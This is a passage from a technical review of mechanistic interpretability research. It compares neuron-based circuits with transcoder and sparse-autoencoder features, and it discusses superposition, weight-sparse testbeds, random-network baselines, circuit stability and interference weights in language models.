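Earlier studies that compared circuits of learned features with circuits of neurons treated the numbers in the MLP's output as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 4,096 numbers in an MLP's output mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. There is also little reason for any one of those numbers to have a meaning of its own, because rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the network's computation essentially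 unchanged. Rotating the neurons' activations would change the computation, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues think this encourages networks to align what they represent with individual neurons.

### Dividing credit with RelP

To find the important neurons, Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, with ten backward passes. They then switched to RelP, which needs only one. RelP leaves the network's forward run unchanged, but when it computes gradients it treats the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the factor σ(g) as constants. A neuron's score is

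score = (h − h′) × ∂m/∂h

where h and h′ are its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∂m/∂h is the gradient of the metric with those factors frozen. If there is no corrupted prompt, h′ is zero.

Even with σ(g) frozen, a gated neuron multiplies two quantities that vary, g and u, and ordinary gradients count such a product twice. Suppose g = 2 and u = 3. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives

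from g: 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28

from u: 3 × (2 × 0.88) = 5.28

The sum is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each product, so g and u each get 2.64. The contributions to a neuron then add up to its activation, and the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

The credit assigned this way can differ from the effect of a change. Setting g to zero would remove the whole activation of 5.28, although g is credited with only 2.64. Freezing σ(g) also alters the slope. At g = 1, the true slope of g × σ(g) is 0.93, but RelP uses 0.73. So although the nodes belong to the network, the edges describe a linearised version of it, as in an attribution graph. Arora and colleagues therefore test their circuits by ablation in the original network.

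### The agreement test

Their main test used four kinds of subject–verb agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues' work, this time on Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They then ran the circuit on 40 other pairs, with every other neuron set to its average activation.

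With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, which could also include the SAEs' errors as nodes. RelP closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, in a network with 458,752 neurons at each token position. Neurons also did well in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers scored them without corrupted prompts.

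These circuits explain a narrow part of the behaviour. Each pair of prompts isolates one grammatical choice, and the test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep working. The 200 neurons therefore don't explain how attention carries the subject's number to the verb.

The connections were also less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness score above 0.8. A graph of that size is too large to read, so a drawing of a neuron circuit has to leave out most of the connections that the scores depend on.

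RelP's advantage may be smaller for larger units. On the MIB benchmark, which uses whole attention heads and MLPs as its units, RelP and one version of EAP both had an average circuit–model distance of 0.08 for Llama 3.1.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They excluded 12 always-active neurons that had appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

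For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of the dataset's examples, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

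Two methods found an intermediate "Texas" step in two different models, which is good evidence for it. But the researchers knew from the earlier work which groups to look for, and they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram. They also chose the factor for each group, so the steering results have the same weakness as other searches for an effective intervention.

The neurons' labels can be wrong too. A language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron, and a second model selected the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues inspected a layer-17 neuron in one of the agreement circuits and found that it activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic label for those activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories". A wrong label wouldn't affect the circuit's scores, but it could mislead a reader about the mechanism.

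### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to the neurons a network already has. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They treated each neuron as two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones, because a strongly active gated neuron responds mainly to one direction, and that direction depends on the sign of the activation. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

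Two-thirds of the way through the models, neuron features were usually a small part of the dictionary but supplied between 38% and 83% of all feature activations, and over half in most of the transcoders. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers. They were also important for at least one behaviour, addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features matching those neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

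Neuron features also account for most of a transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, all the other features together had a similarity to the Jacobian of only about 0.05, compared with 0.3 for the whole transcoder. So in late layers, many nodes in a transcoder graph are already close to neurons, and it is unclear how well the others describe the MLP's response to its inputs.

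Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether a second training run would find the same features. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted how many features in one run had a close match in the other.

| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
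| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had only about twice as many stable features. In the largest, the stable features supplied 13.7% of activations. Many of the other features had moved only partway from their random starting directions during training. Two researchers could therefore train the same kind of transcoder on the same layer and draw graphs with mostly different nodes. Both graphs might be valid ways of dividing up the computation, but the random start, not the network, would determine which one each researcher got.

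This result depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features, but only 13,000 neuron features. Most of its stable features were therefore not copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not determine what they were. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs also use JumpReLU, so the instability of TopK features may be weak evidence about their graphs.

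### What transcoders add

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement model from only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, its reconstruction error was larger than if it had predicted the average output every time. The neurons matched the original network's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did only with the trained linear correction, and even then their reconstruction error was much higher than the transcoders'.

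The comparison of output probabilities gives the neurons an advantage, because the correction was trained directly to reduce differences in those probabilities, while standard transcoders are trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. The correction is also learned, so this replacement model no longer consists only of the network's own parts.

Transcoder features were clearly better than neurons at representing specific word pairs, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs with transcoder features and 0.0% with neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, so the size of the advantage depends on the model and the transcoder.

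A classifier that used eight of the neurons could detect the word pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons carry the information. But no single neuron represents "social security", so a circuit that depended on the phrase would be easier to read with a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the network itself treats such features as units.

Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features when weaker activations are included. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to say which unit a new passage activated. When the passages came from the strongest activations, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons. The problem may be worse in early layers, where Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect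 that neurons have more mixed meanings.

In attribution graphs for 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. When the graph is built from neurons, the omitted neurons count as error. The Gemma Scope graphs therefore left less influence unexplained, but they were not necessarily more faithful.

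One small case suggests that a transcoder can clarify a computation the model actually performs. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, each of which also responds to other things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red.

### The dispute over superposition

If networks use superposition, the neurons in a circuit would still be real parts of the network, and their measured effects would still be correct. But a researcher would have to work out which of a neuron's uses mattered on each prompt, and might need many neurons to follow a single concept.

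Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that this is rarely necessary. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on which activations are weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

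He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these uses were unrelated, although each developed from the one before. If superposition were the cause, we would expect more arbitrary combinations.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit he and Olah presented in 2020 as an example of superposition. In an image model, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they thought later neurons would recover it from that combination. He now says no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

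Mixed neurons wouldn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, such as when the network uses perpendicular directions for its features that don't line up with its neurons.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), working at Goodfire, where Cammarata also works, tested related claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions were also good enough to simulate strong activations and undo 73% of the repairable damage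 from ablating a neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, extended the pruning test to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the larger model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron were easy to understand, a nearly complete account of the computation for one token would be far too long to read. Arora and colleagues' circuits are small because they explain only a single choice.

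In the same reply, inneratom-ai questions whether neurons in mixtures of experts are as selective as they seem. In two such models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the way the network sorts tokens among experts, though inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the choice of prompts. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where neurons that are easy to interpret on ordinary text may not be easy to interpret.

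Earlier evidence suggests that the answer varies by layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested for over 100 features in seven language models. Early layers represented many of them in superposition, through sparse combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results fit this pattern, since neuron features were rare in early layers and their word-pair tests used only the first six layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image model, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The AlexNet result may not apply to newer networks, since Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of another early image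 model to its architecture.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a neuron to have one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several criteria, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases even though the inputs seem unrelated.

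In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Their companion study, *Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but could steer a model about as well as trained methods.

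Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens measures how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, averages the response over many prompts and converts it into scores for tokens, as Elie explains in *J-space, open models*. A neuron's effect on a particular prompt can differ from the average, so Shone and Dunlap also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off.

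In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference and the stream has a greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, nearly 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. If she is right, neurons are good units for describing what MLPs do, but the connections between them will still contain interference. Two neurons could have a nonzero virtual weight just because their directions overlap slightly in the stream. A circuit that included this connection would show a real influence that serves no purpose in the computation.

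## Trials on networks with known circuits and on random networks

Circuit tracing needs testing both on networks whose circuits researchers already know and on networks with random weights, just as a diagnostic test needs checking on people with and without the disease. A good method should recover the known circuits and find no mechanism in the random networks, or at least score much worse on them than on trained networks.

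### Networks with an answer key

The first known circuits used to test tracing methods came from programs. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher wrote the program, so she knows what each component does. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of networks trained by gradient descent. The training pushes chosen components to play the roles that a program assigns them, and the remaining components to have no effect. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but most of the tasks are still small algorithms.

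A newer approach is to train a network on real text or code under a constraint that makes its circuits easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread a concept across many of them.

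They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that switches off as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. A node is a single neuron or channel that a layer reads or writes, and switching it off means fixing its value at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

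The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough that a person can check all nine weights. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

In a circuit for closing nested lists, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The average falls as the list grows. A total signal of 2, for example, gives 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full, unpruned model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than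 the circuit's size, because the prediction could have failed.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But the circuit a weight-sparse network uses for a task isn't known in advance, so researchers still have to find it by pruning, which can be misleading.

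### Circuits that pruning creates

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits again, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which sentences that should continue with "he" or "she" had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruned model was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, versus around 10 for the real task. The network had never learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled this circuit from parts that normally do other things.

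Pruning also changed how the model performed real tasks. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded only to names. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a rule that matched the first person's gender worked as well as one that took the opposite of the second person's. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and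 data orders. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

Drori set excluded nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but thinks that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. The results are therefore evidence against searching for the smallest circuit that keeps the loss low, not against weight-sparse training. A commenter on the post explained that such a search can leave out important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter suggested switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly minimise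 the loss, but hasn't tested this.

### The Sparse Transformer testbed

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) constrains the activations instead of the weights. Its five-layer language model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but only the 8 most active can fire at each token. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. SAEs and transcoders are designed to find a sum of this kind, so researchers can compare the sum they produce with the true one.

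The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activated it from text that didn't with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, 8 of them active at a time. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature whose vector pointed in the most similar direction, then averaged the cosine similarities.

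| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.0094 | 0.0358 |
| Similarity to the neurons' output vectors | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| Similarity to the neurons' input vectors | 0.564 | – |

The SAE reads the MLP's output, so it has no vectors that can be compared with the neurons' input vectors. The transcoder also did better than the SAE with 4 or 16 active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues, citing *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), think this is because an SAE can reach a low error with any geometrically convenient set of directions. A transcoder must also predict from the MLP's input when each direction is needed.

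The transcoder's features are still far from the real neurons. A cosine similarity of 0.709 is an angle of about 45°, at which only half of a vector's squared length (0.709² ≈ 0.50) lies along its best match. If the 8,192 learned directions were random, the average best match in this 256-dimensional space would be about 0.24. Although the transcoder had the right form, size and sparsity to copy the layer exactly, it learned a different set of features that reproduces the output with less than 1% error. The mismatch resembles the one in Olah's absolute-value network, but this network was trained on text.

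Some of the mismatch may matter little, because neurons that rarely fire contribute almost nothing to the transcoder's error but count as much as any other in the average. An average of 0.71 could also mean that the transcoder matched half the neurons perfectly and the other half poorly, with a similarity of 0.42. Features that match no neuron are another kind of error, but they don't lower the average, which measures only how closely each real neuron matches a feature.

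### Whether the results transfer

The testbed is unusually favorable to a transcoder. In an ordinary network, the MLP's output isn't a sum of a few neurons' vectors, and nobody knows how many features to look for. A transcoder could therefore do worse at recovering sparse units in an ordinary network, which may not have any.

To see how such units might be hidden, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which it did with an error of 0.078. Each dense neuron mainly combined about 150 sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. For example, one combined neurons that promote words for body parts with neurons that promote expressions of time. Superposition predicts this kind of mixing. But the dense layer was a compressed copy of a sparse one, so it illustrates superposition without showing that ordinary networks contain it. Training a transcoder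 on the dense copy would be a harder and more relevant test, and the correct features would still be known, since they are the sparse layer's neurons.

Gao and colleagues looked for a direct link between sparse and dense networks by training a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's channel that records the type of quotation mark, then converted this change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Some sparse units therefore seem to have counterparts in the dense model, though Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

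Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so this method can't produce interpretable versions of the largest models. The weight-sparse models' circuits for harder tasks still contain nodes with several roles.

### A partial check in GPT-2

Researchers can run a rougher check on an ordinary network if one of its circuits has already been studied by other means. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien examined how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found MLP neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress earlier years. Their finding doesn't depend on transcoders, but it can't fully settle whether a traced circuit is correct, since the circuit they found failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests.

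Goodfire traced this prompt with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), then measured how the most influential features changed the score of each possible answer for about 100 starting years. The two accounts broadly agree. In the graph, information flows from the starting year to the end of the prompt, where features promote larger numbers. In ordinary text, several of these features activate just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and one also activates before a later date written in Roman numerals.

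The CLT's features differ in detail from the neurons found in 2023, whose effects depended on the starting year. One of the CLT's top features mainly promotes years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year is 90. Other features are very narrow, including one that affects the answer only when the starting year is 11. One influential feature promotes small numbers, which are usually wrong answers in this task. Some features promote even numbers or multiples of five and have no clear counterparts in the earlier account.

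Many narrow features could add up to a general comparison, which would make the CLT's account true but needlessly long. Or the CLT may have replaced a comparison with a table of cases. One prompt isn't enough to tell which is right, because selecting features by their influence when the year is 11 favours features specific to 11. Goodfire suggests combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

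### Networks with nothing to find

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that an SAE's features can get good automatic scores even in a random network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for circuit discovery and for methods that match an algorithm to a network's internal states. Drori cites earlier work that made a network with random weights perform well on vision tasks just by switching off parts of it.

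One reader of Drori's post objected that a search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that doesn't mean we can learn nothing about a screw's purpose by examining it. A circuit in a trained network can be real even if the same method also finds circuits in random networks. But its score is then evidence that it is real only to the extent that it exceeds the random networks' scores.

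Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, p = 4/101 ≈ 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

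They demonstrated the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information that the probes read is already in the tokens and is preserved when a random network processes them.

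The choice of random network determines what the test can show. Méloux and colleagues tested probes that locate places on a map, keeping the token embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomising only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to 38% after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had contributed something beyond the embeddings.

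Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a low bar. A false circuit could pass by exploiting structure in the trained network, as Drori's nonsense circuit may have done. Detecting such a circuit requires randomising the task instead of the weights.

### How much a circuit varies

Researchers can also check whether a method gives consistent results without using a random network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2, the exact effect of patching an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With EAP, which approximates this effect using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

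They then made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats, and found a circuit for each dataset. They compared circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 would score 14/26 ≈ 0.54. The average score was 0.56, and it rose to about 0.8 when they used freshly generated or paraphrased prompts instead. Drawing with repeats leaves out over a third of the original prompts each time, so it has a similar effect to using a smaller dataset.

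Changing the method's settings could matter more. For the "greater than" task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave 10. Their overlap score of 0.086 means they shared only 3 edges, although each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On the other two tasks, this model's circuits disagreed with the full model on roughly 70% to 80% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence of how much good circuits vary.

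Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. They add that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more data or a better estimate might make the results converge.

### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR. They searched for explanations in two ways.

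In the first, they tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are off, 1 when only one is on and 3 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as true, and an AND gate if the threshold is 2.

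In the second approach, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that fit the network's depth. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

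The argument from these counts has four steps:

1. Researchers accept an explanation because it passes certain tests, such as reproducing the output or predicting the effect of swapped activations.
2. In this network, many explanations pass those tests perfectly.
3. The explanations conflict, because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.
4. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation describes the network's own mechanism.

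The third step is the most open to doubt. One working circuit can contain another, so 85 circuits are not 85 separate mechanisms, and two different circuits may both be present and active. How far the result extends is also unclear. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when a network was trained on several functions at once, up to four, and language models learn far more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

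### Three replies

Stricter tests can rule out some of the rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Circuits with only A, only B or both all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem. Also, the XOR explanations had already passed a test with interventions.

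Checking every intermediate step, as transcoder training does for each MLP's output, rules out many wrong explanations that match the final answer, but not all of them. The cross-layer transcoder in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* matched both layers of a Boolean network perfectly and still skipped a step of the computation. Transcoders trained from different random starts can also fit the same layer with largely different features.

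The third reply is that a useful explanation doesn't have to be unique. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues made this argument for distributed alignment search after critics showed that it can work through dormant pathways. They said its explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. Classical mechanics similarly has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions, which describe the world in different terms but make the same prediction for every experiment. Rival circuits often make different predictions. Drori's pruned circuits, for example, agreed on the prompts used to find them but gave opposite answers when both people in the sentence had the same gender.

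## From one prompt to many inputs

Drori's pruned circuits worked on the kind of sentence he had used to find them but failed on other kinds. An attribution graph is built from only one prompt. The graph for 36 + 59, for example, doesn't show whether 7 + 8 activates the same features for sums ending in 5, or whether numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate those features outside arithmetic.

To make a claim about all inputs, a researcher would need to know which connections are the same on every prompt, which features are ever active together, and where the attention heads attend in each context. A transcoder's weights give her only the first of these.

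### Virtual weights and interference

The virtual weight between two per-layer features, dᵢ · eⱼ, uses the source's only decoder vector. A cross-layer feature has several, so Ameisen and colleagues add up those that write before the target reads:

V(s→t) = eₜ · Σₗ dₛₗ, for l from the source's layer to the layer before the target's

If the source is at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, the sum covers layers 3, 4 and 5. V leaves out what attention heads carry between token positions, because that depends on the prompt's attention patterns.

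*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes reading general circuits in vision models directly from a cross-layer transcoder's fixed weights. But those weights can include connections the network never uses. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly all of them overlap a little. As a result, two features that never activate together can still have a large virtual weight between them, called an interference weight.

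Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. A few of the connected features made sense, including one for the sport Ultimate frisbee, but many had no clear relation to games. To filter these out, the researchers used statistics on which features are active together. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

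TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where i is the source, j is the target, and E is an average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by how active the target is there. (An earlier version, which Dunefsky and colleagues also used, counts every token where the target is active equally.)

Suppose the game feature's average activation is 0.02. It has a virtual weight of 0.5 from a chess feature and 4 from a tax-law feature that is never active at the same time. If E[aᵢaⱼ] is 0.06 for chess, then

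chess: 0.5 × 0.06 / 0.02 = 1.5

tax law: 4 × 0 / 0.02 = 0

The larger weight drops out. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the real feature's connections this way, many more of them made sense, and Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top.

But TWERA relies heavily on the activation statistics. A feature with a virtual weight of only 0.05 would score 2, more than chess, if its weighted average activation were 40. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values.

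The measure also handles inhibition badly, because the more reliably one feature suppresses another, the more their connection looks like interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. If this suppression always works, the two are never active together, and TWERA gives their connection a score of zero, the same as for tax law.

### Scoring every weight in a small model

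A connection that looks odd and goes unused may be interference. The evidence is stronger if removing the connection doesn't make the model worse at predicting text. Turner, Wu and Batson reported such a test at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Their model had one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They trained a transcoder for its MLP, then wrote out every fixed connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those through attention heads. This gave about 331 million virtual weights. When the transcoder's error is added back, these weights reproduce the model's output exactly.

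They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is

effectiveness = ½w² × E[s²p(1 − p)]

With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105, over 200 times as much. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

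For example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions on that data worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", and ranking by effectiveness put the weights to "T" and "E" first. This is clearer evidence of interference than the game feature because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a faulty transcoder can't be the cause.

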